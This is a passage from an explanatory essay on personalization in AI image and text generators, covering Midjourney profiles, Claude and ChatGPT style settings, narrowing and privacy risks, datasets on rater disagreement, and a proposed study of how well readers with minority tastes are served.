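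Draft mode in V8.1 and V8.2 produces a larger slate of 24 pictures per request. With the odds assumed in the Krea example, the chance that at least one picture suits the user rises from 34 percent with four pictures to 92 percent with 24. A strong style reference would reduce this benefit by making the pictures more alike.

When V8 entered testing, pictures made with style references or moodboards cost four times as much as standard ones, so users who wanted something other than the default paid extra. Midjourney soon introduced a version of both tools that cost a quarter as much, according to Cooper.

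### Presets and instructions in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic's and OpenAI's controls require much less effort than 200 ratings, but they collect much less information about taste. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* announced formal, concise and explanatory presets for Claude. Users can also create a custom style by uploading a file or pasting in text. According to Anthropic's instructions, Claude then analyzes the writing and generates a matching style.

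Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* distinguishes these styles from two kinds of written instructions. Profile preferences apply to all of a user's conversations, while project instructions apply only within one project. A novelist could use a project to keep the rules for a bleak thriller out of a picture book, for the same reason that Midjourney users keep separate profiles.

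ChatGPT's users can choose a personality, such as "Friendly". OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also lists controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. The warmth menu has three settings. If the other three menus also have three each, users can choose from 81 combinations, but none would indicate whether a reader prefers an unreliable narrator or an unhappy ending.

Users can state such preferences directly in custom instructions. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends using these together with memory, which keeps information about the user for later conversations. However, it warns that a saved preference for serious, professional replies may weaken the personality the user has chosen. A user who saved that preference for work emails might then get stiffer bedtime stories without knowing why.

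| Feature | Source of the taste | What it probably changes |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney profile | Learned from choices | The generator's behavior, through a code |
| Midjourney moodboard or style reference | Copied from samples | The generator's behavior, through pictures or a code |
| Midjourney Style Creator | Learned from choices about one look | The generator's behavior, through a code |
| Claude custom style | Copied from samples | The prompt |
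| Claude preferences and project instructions | Written by the user | The prompt |
| ChatGPT personality and characteristics | Set by hand from menus | The prompt |
| ChatGPT custom instructions | Written by the user | The prompt |
| ChatGPT memory | Saved information about the user | The prompt |

The last column is partly inference. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what the settings do more than how they work, but users can switch between settings instantly, which suggests that the companies add text to the prompt rather than retrain the model. None of these features generates several stories and uses a personal reward model to pick the best one for the user.

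The companies present these controls mainly as ways to set tone and format, and offer no evidence about whether readers enjoy the resulting fiction more. An easy blind test would have each user choose between a story that followed their own settings and one that followed another user's.

### A writer's voice and a reader's taste

Copying how someone writes is a different task from learning what they like to read. A person who writes short, plain emails may love long, ornate fantasy novels. If Claude wrote that person a story in the style of their emails, they might not like it, even if the style matched perfectly.

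Matching a voice is useful when the user is the author. Someone who asks for the next paragraph of their own novel needs it to fit the previous one, even if they prefer reading other kinds of prose. OpenAI similarly suggests style samples to help marketing teams keep to a brand's voice. In both cases, the text is meant for other readers, and the author's voice doesn't show what they like.

Copying a person's voice and pleasing a reader also need different tests. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* measures word overlap with a person's own text, which can help show whether an assistant has copied that person's voice, but not whether a reader likes the story.

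A user could bring Claude's writing closer to their taste by giving it a passage by a favorite author. But one passage can't show whether the reader likes the author for the sentences, the subject or the plots, and an assistant that analyzes style would mostly pick up the sentences. Training on an author's collected books gets closer still, but it raises the legal problems described earlier.

The difference matters less to most users making pictures. Few have a drawing style of their own to reproduce, so they usually fill a moodboard with pictures they like. But when a designer is working for a client, a profile trained on the designer's choices would produce pictures that suit the designer's taste rather than the client's.

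### Learning the tool or letting it learn

thesephist compares Midjourney's profiles to a navigation system that gives turn-by-turn directions, and direct controls to a map. Both get the user to the destination, but the map also teaches the area. Someone who experiments with prompts and references learns what the generator can do and may discover what they like along the way. Someone who only rates pictures gets a result without learning how to change it.

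Whether this matters depends on the user. A parent who wants one good bedtime story would happily press a button that produced it, but an illustrator who is still developing a style might lose something by doing so. A learned profile can still give the illustrator a useful starting point, because the generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out.

### Narrowing

A learned profile can narrow what a user sees if it keeps learning from pictures it has already influenced. Suppose someone likes two styles equally, and a service shows each style in proportion to the user's past clicks on it. If the user starts with one click on each, the long-run share of either style is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 percent. One in five such users would by chance end up seeing a single style more than 90 percent of the time.

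Starting with 20 clicks on each style makes this much less likely, and about 99 percent of such users would keep each style between 30 and 70 percent. But if the service exaggerates small leads, for example by showing styles in proportion to the square of their clicks, one style eventually takes over completely.

Midjourney's ranking system seems to have some protection against this. Likes, which users give while browsing, have only a very slight effect on the global profile. Gwern complained that the pairs he was given to rank had nothing to do with his existing profile, but this also meant that he kept seeing pictures outside it. A better system for choosing pairs should therefore still include some pictures that the profile predicts the user won't like.

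Narrowing could still happen during normal use, when someone leaves a profile on for months and rarely sees the alternatives. Profiles may also be slow to follow a change in taste. If all ratings count equally, adding 200 new ones to a profile with 9,000 makes them about 2 percent of the total. Starting a new profile would be quicker. Written instructions can also go out of date, but the user can read them and delete the line that no longer applies.

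### Privacy and portability

A record of thousands of choices can reveal things a person would not put in writing. Gwern rated pictures other people had generated, and after several days he could recognize the sexual interests of particular users from their repeated requests. Those users may not have expected a stranger to study their pictures.

Sharing a profile code has a similar risk. The code doesn't list the owner's ratings, but anyone who has it can generate pictures that show the owner's taste. Deleting a moodboard doesn't fully withdraw it, because codes already made from it keep working. Written preferences are easier to check for private information, although people may reveal more about themselves this way than through ratings.

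Moving a profile to a newer model has become easier. In 2025, rankings made for Midjourney V7 did not affect the anime model niji 6. By 2026, Midjourney was promising that personalization would stay consistent between V7 and V8.1, and its *Using the Website* says a V7 global profile also works with V8.2. The company hasn't published a measure of how closely the results match.

Moving to a competitor is much harder. A profile code works only inside Midjourney, so a user who leaves has to start rating again. Users can take the pictures in a moodboard to any service that accepts references, and their custom instructions to any assistant that reads text. A company could make learned profiles portable by letting users download the pictures they compared and the choices they made, which another company could use to fit its own profile.

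## Measuring whether minority readers are served

Midjourney, Anthropic and OpenAI offer profiles and styles but don't show which users benefit from them. To find out, researchers need several people's opinions of the same work, a record of who held each opinion, and a way of combining the opinions that doesn't hide those of the minority. Three public datasets provide some of this, although none of them is mainly about fiction.

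### Twenty-five opinions of every answer

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. GPT-4o labeled 58 percent of them as asking for creative content. That label probably covers a lot of practical writing, since the requests range from a short story about a colorful toad to a Google ad for a car-cleaning service.

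For 50 of the requests, the researchers picked 15 different answers and had 25 people rate each one from 1 to 5. They also had 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of answers per request. Most datasets have between one and three raters per item. If one reader in ten has an unusual taste, 73 percent of panels of three will include no one with that taste, compared with 7 percent of panels of 25.

The 2,296 raters gave an average of about 14 judgments each, which is too few to describe anyone's taste. They also rated whether an answer had "overall high quality for achieving the user's goal", not whether they liked it.

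Jiang and colleagues also measured how alike the models' answers were. They had each of 25 models answer each of 100 requests 50 times, then calculated the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between two models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

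Unrelated answers set a low baseline for similarity because they share no topic, length or vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead measured the similarity between answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median was already 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of the range between models is about what different ideas would produce. Some repetition remains, since similarities above 0.8 were two to three times as common in Jiang and colleagues' data as among pairs with different ideas. But neither team has a matching set of human answers, so we don't know whether people would repeat themselves less.

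Counting ideas is more informative for a reader than measuring embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. A reader who wants a different comparison and sees four of these answers at random has a 58 percent chance of finding at least one. Among answers from 43 older models, 90.2 percent had a river, which lowers the chance to 34 percent. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so the chances are probably better for most requests.

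### Scores for answers that divide people

Jiang and colleagues then tested six reward models and several AI judges, which are language models that rate answers according to written instructions. They calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the average human rating, first for all 750 answers and then for those that divided the raters most. They describe the drop as a loss of calibration. Its size depends heavily on how they measured disagreement:

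| Measure of disagreement | Scored by | All 750 answers | 120 most divided | 60 most divided | 30 most divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, highest when ratings are spread evenly | Reward models | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| | AI judges | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Share of raters who didn't give the most common rating | Reward models | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| | AI judges | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

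On the 60 most divided answers, reward models' correlation fell by nearly half on the first measure and hardly at all on the second. The last column is weak evidence because a correlation based on 30 answers can easily be off by 0.35 in either direction.

The drop was clearer for pairs, where the best reward model's correlation fell from 0.40 on all 500 pairs to 0.17 on the 325 most divided, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.24 to 0.03. However, the formula for choosing these pairs counts half of the "similar" votes as disagreement. A pair that all 25 people found equally good gets a disagreement score of 0.50, while one that split them 13 to 12 gets 0.48. The "divided" pairs therefore include some where readers had no preference.

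Part of the drop is also arithmetic. An answer can't have a very high or very low average rating if people disagree about it, so the averages of divided answers lie close together and are harder to rank. Suppose the true averages of all answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 1. A scorer that predicted every true average exactly would have a correlation of 0.93 with the averages measured from 25 raters. If these standard deviations were 0.2 and 1.4 for divided answers, its correlation would be only 0.58.

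The weak correlation on the full set is more worrying than the drop. A correlation of 0.33 means that a reward model's scores explain only about 11 percent of the variation in how the answers rank, across disputed and undisputed answers together.

### Keeping track of who was asked

The two other datasets link every choice to a person. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Each person held about six conversations. In each conversation, up to four of 21 chatbots answered the opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

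Little of this concerns creative work. The researchers asked for two thirds of the conversations to be about values or controversies. They also told the chatbots to answer in 50 words or fewer, a third the length of the excerpts in *LiteraryTaste*.

Among the Americans, even the most popular chatbot was the first choice no more than 45 percent of the time when it appeared with up to three others, where picking at random from four would give 25 percent. Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels choosing one chatbot for everyone. Chatbots chosen by panels of 100 white Americans served the whole American population better on average than those chosen by representative panels, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white panels, even though their choices left non-white people worse off.

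In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people are offered answers they want. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each, three of them selected to express different values. For example, a message to someone grieving can draw on religious faith or avoid it.

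People's choices varied widely in every country, but all 21 models favored secular values over traditional ones and personal freedom over security, at least when answering in English. The models covered the preferences of only 41 percent of people, and even that figure overstates their coverage because it counts people who were more secular or more focused on freedom than any model.

When four answers were generated independently, only 15 percent of sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30 percent included one that emphasized security. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

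Training worked much better with varied answers. The researchers tried to teach models each set of values from preference data. When the answers in that data were generated independently, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With varied answers from a single model, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. An AI judge both labeled the training pairs and picked the winners, so the experiment shows that models learn a consistent preference more easily from varied answers, and it doesn't establish whether real people liked the results.

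Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. The median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts. The survey covers writing help among other everyday uses, but the researchers varied the answers by values, not by style or plot. The problem they found still applies to fiction, because raters can choose only among the stories they see.

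### Why a win rate can't answer the question

A generator can win most of the votes on a leaderboard while losing heavily among people with unusual tastes, as in the earlier Krea 2 example. Its ranking also depends on who votes. In PRISM, one small open model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Removing known distortions, such as the extra votes image generators get for attractive faces, would not solve this, because the remaining votes would still be pooled.

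Leaderboard voters also normally see only one output from each system, so a generator gets no credit for offering four different stories or for controls that would have helped the voter get a better one. Benchmarks with one correct label per item can't measure the value of such variety or controls either.

### Five measures that keep readers separate

| Measure | What to calculate | Mistake to avoid |
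|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per reader | Share of each reader's new choices that the model predicts | Reporting only the average |
| Worst-served tenth | Average satisfaction of the least satisfied 10 percent of readers | Finding these readers and measuring them with the same ratings |
| Readers served by k outputs | Share of readers who like at least one of k outputs | Measuring how different the outputs are instead |
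| Calibration on divided works | Gap between the predicted and actual share of readers who like a work | Comparing predictions only with the average rating |
| Gain over a good default | Each reader's satisfaction minus their satisfaction with the best single output for everyone | Choosing a weak default |

Luck can make the worst-served tenth of readers look worse served than they are. If a model predicts every reader's choices with 65 percent accuracy and researchers test it on 20 choices per reader, its measured accuracy for the bottom tenth will be about 46 percent, even though it serves every reader equally well. Researchers can avoid this by using half of each reader's choices to find the bottom tenth and the other half to measure the model's accuracy for that group.

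Calibration isn't enough on its own either. In the running example, the pooled model correctly predicts that 45 percent of choices will go to story B, so it is perfectly calibrated on that pair even though it has no information about which readers are the fans.

The two measures that matter most for a slate are easy to calculate. Let u<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>j</sub>) be reader i's rating of output j, and let t be the lowest rating that counts as liking something. For N readers, the share served by k outputs is:

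$$S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{j \le k} u_i(y_j) \ge t\Big]$$

For the worst-served tenth, take each reader's highest rating among the k outputs, then average the lowest 10 percent of these. Here are invented ratings from 1 to 10 for three stories by generator P and three by generator Q:

| Readers | P1 | P2 | P3 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six who like brisk plots | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
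| Two who like dense prose | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| One who likes bleak endings | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| One who likes experimental forms | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If a rating of 7 counts as liking a story, the results are:

| Result | Generator P | Generator Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of one story | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Votes won, one random story against another | 61% | 39% |
| Readers who like at least one of three | 60% | 90% |
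| Best of three for the worst-served tenth | 3 | 4 |

P would lead a leaderboard by about 74 Elo points. It is the better choice for a service that gives everyone one random story, while Q is better for one that lets readers choose. The last row shows why one measure isn't enough, because Q serves nine readers out of ten, but the tenth, who likes experimental forms, gets nothing better from Q than from P.

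One reader's 7 may mean the same as another's 5, so it is safer to ask readers a concrete question, such as whether they would have finished the story if nobody had paid them.

### Readers who don't exist

Studying real readers is expensive, and their data is private, so researchers often simulate them. In *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (Abdal, Burgess and colleagues, 2026), a picture passes if a person or an AI judge can't distinguish it from something a given individual might create or share. The test used about 10,000 invented people, such as a 37-year-old doctor from Sucre, Bolivia, who specializes in bioinformatics. A language model wrote each person's background, a list of visual details that fit it, and captions for 30 pictures the person might post.

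Abdal and colleagues found that an automatic score agreed well with human and AI judges, then used it for about 120,000 evaluations. The score compares the text of a prompt with the invented description and captions, and adds credit for novelty. It takes little computation and protects privacy, and researchers can use it to check whether a system uses the information in a profile.

But the human judges could only say what seemed right for such a person, because no real one was there to like or dislike the picture. This favors stereotypes. A real doctor from Sucre might love Danish furniture and dislike every picture that outsiders would expect a Bolivian to post. People also enjoy looking at many things they would never make or share.

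Similarly, an AI judge's high overall accuracy is no reason to trust it as a substitute for real readers with minority tastes. Suppose 10 of every 100 readers like a story, and a judge guesses each reader's opinion correctly 85 percent of the time, about as well as Zhang and colleagues' judge identified traditional and secular values. It would find 8.5 of the 10 fans but also mistake 13.5 other readers for fans, so most of the readers it identified as fans would not like the story. A judge that predicted nobody would like the story would be 90 percent accurate but find no fans.

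Simulated readers are still useful for checking whether a method can recover a taste that the researchers put into the data, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with their 60 artificial raters. But they can't show which tastes real people have or whether the results please them. Privacy doesn't rule out using real people. Participants in *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences* made their choices in short sessions after being told that aggregated results might be published without their names.

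### A study that could answer it

A study of fiction should start by finding readers with unusual tastes. If such readers make up a tenth of the population, an ordinary sample of 300 will contain only about 30 of them, and the estimate of how many are satisfied will have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The researchers could instead have 1,500 people compare 15 pairs of excerpts each, then invite 150 whose choices were unusual and 150 others to take part in the study. With 150 unusual readers, the margin falls to about 8 points. The researchers can later weight the results to match the population.

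The excerpts must include unusual writing, or unusual readers will have nothing to choose. The developer also must not have trained any general model on these people's earlier choices. The developer can use the 15 choices to personalize the stories, but should test with new ones.

A few weeks later, all the readers should judge some of the same pairs again. If the readers who first seemed unusual no longer do, their choices were mostly noise, and the study has no minority group to measure. The repeated choices also show the highest accuracy a model could reach. If readers repeat their earlier choice 70 percent of the time and are equally consistent on every pair, even a perfect model would predict only about 82 percent of their choices, so a model with 65 percent accuracy should be compared with that limit rather than with 100 percent.

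Each reader would then read three complete stories in each of four conditions, in random order and without knowing which condition a story came from:

1. **Strong default:** the best story for readers in general, chosen by a good pooled model.
2. **Slate:** a story the reader picks after seeing the openings of three different ones.
3. **Own version:** a story personalized for the reader.
4. **Stranger's version:** a story personalized for someone with a different taste.

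Many of the studies described earlier had no condition like the fourth, so their participants may have liked a change that would have pleased anyone. The slate condition isn't fully blind, since readers know they chose, but the researchers could offer three openings in every condition and, in the other three conditions, have every opening lead to the same kind of story.

At 5,000 words per story, each person would read 60,000 words, not counting the openings. That would take 4 to 10 hours and, at the rates paid for *LiteraryTaste*, cost $200 per reader, or $60,000 in all, plus $22,500 for the first round. For another $18,000, thirty of the readers could also compare two complete novels. This would test whether a style that pleases someone for 20 pages still pleases them after 300.

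The readers must also read the stories themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Participants who copied a chatbot's opinion of each story would probably look like typical readers, which would hide the minority readers the study is about. Questions about small details won't catch this because a chatbot can answer them, so holding some sessions in person would be safer.

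An evaluation should report results for unusual readers separately from everyone else's. Suppose personalization raises satisfaction among unusual readers from 40 to 70 percent and makes no difference to anyone else. If unusual readers are a tenth of the population, overall satisfaction rises by only 3 points, less than the margin of error in an ordinary survey of 300 people.
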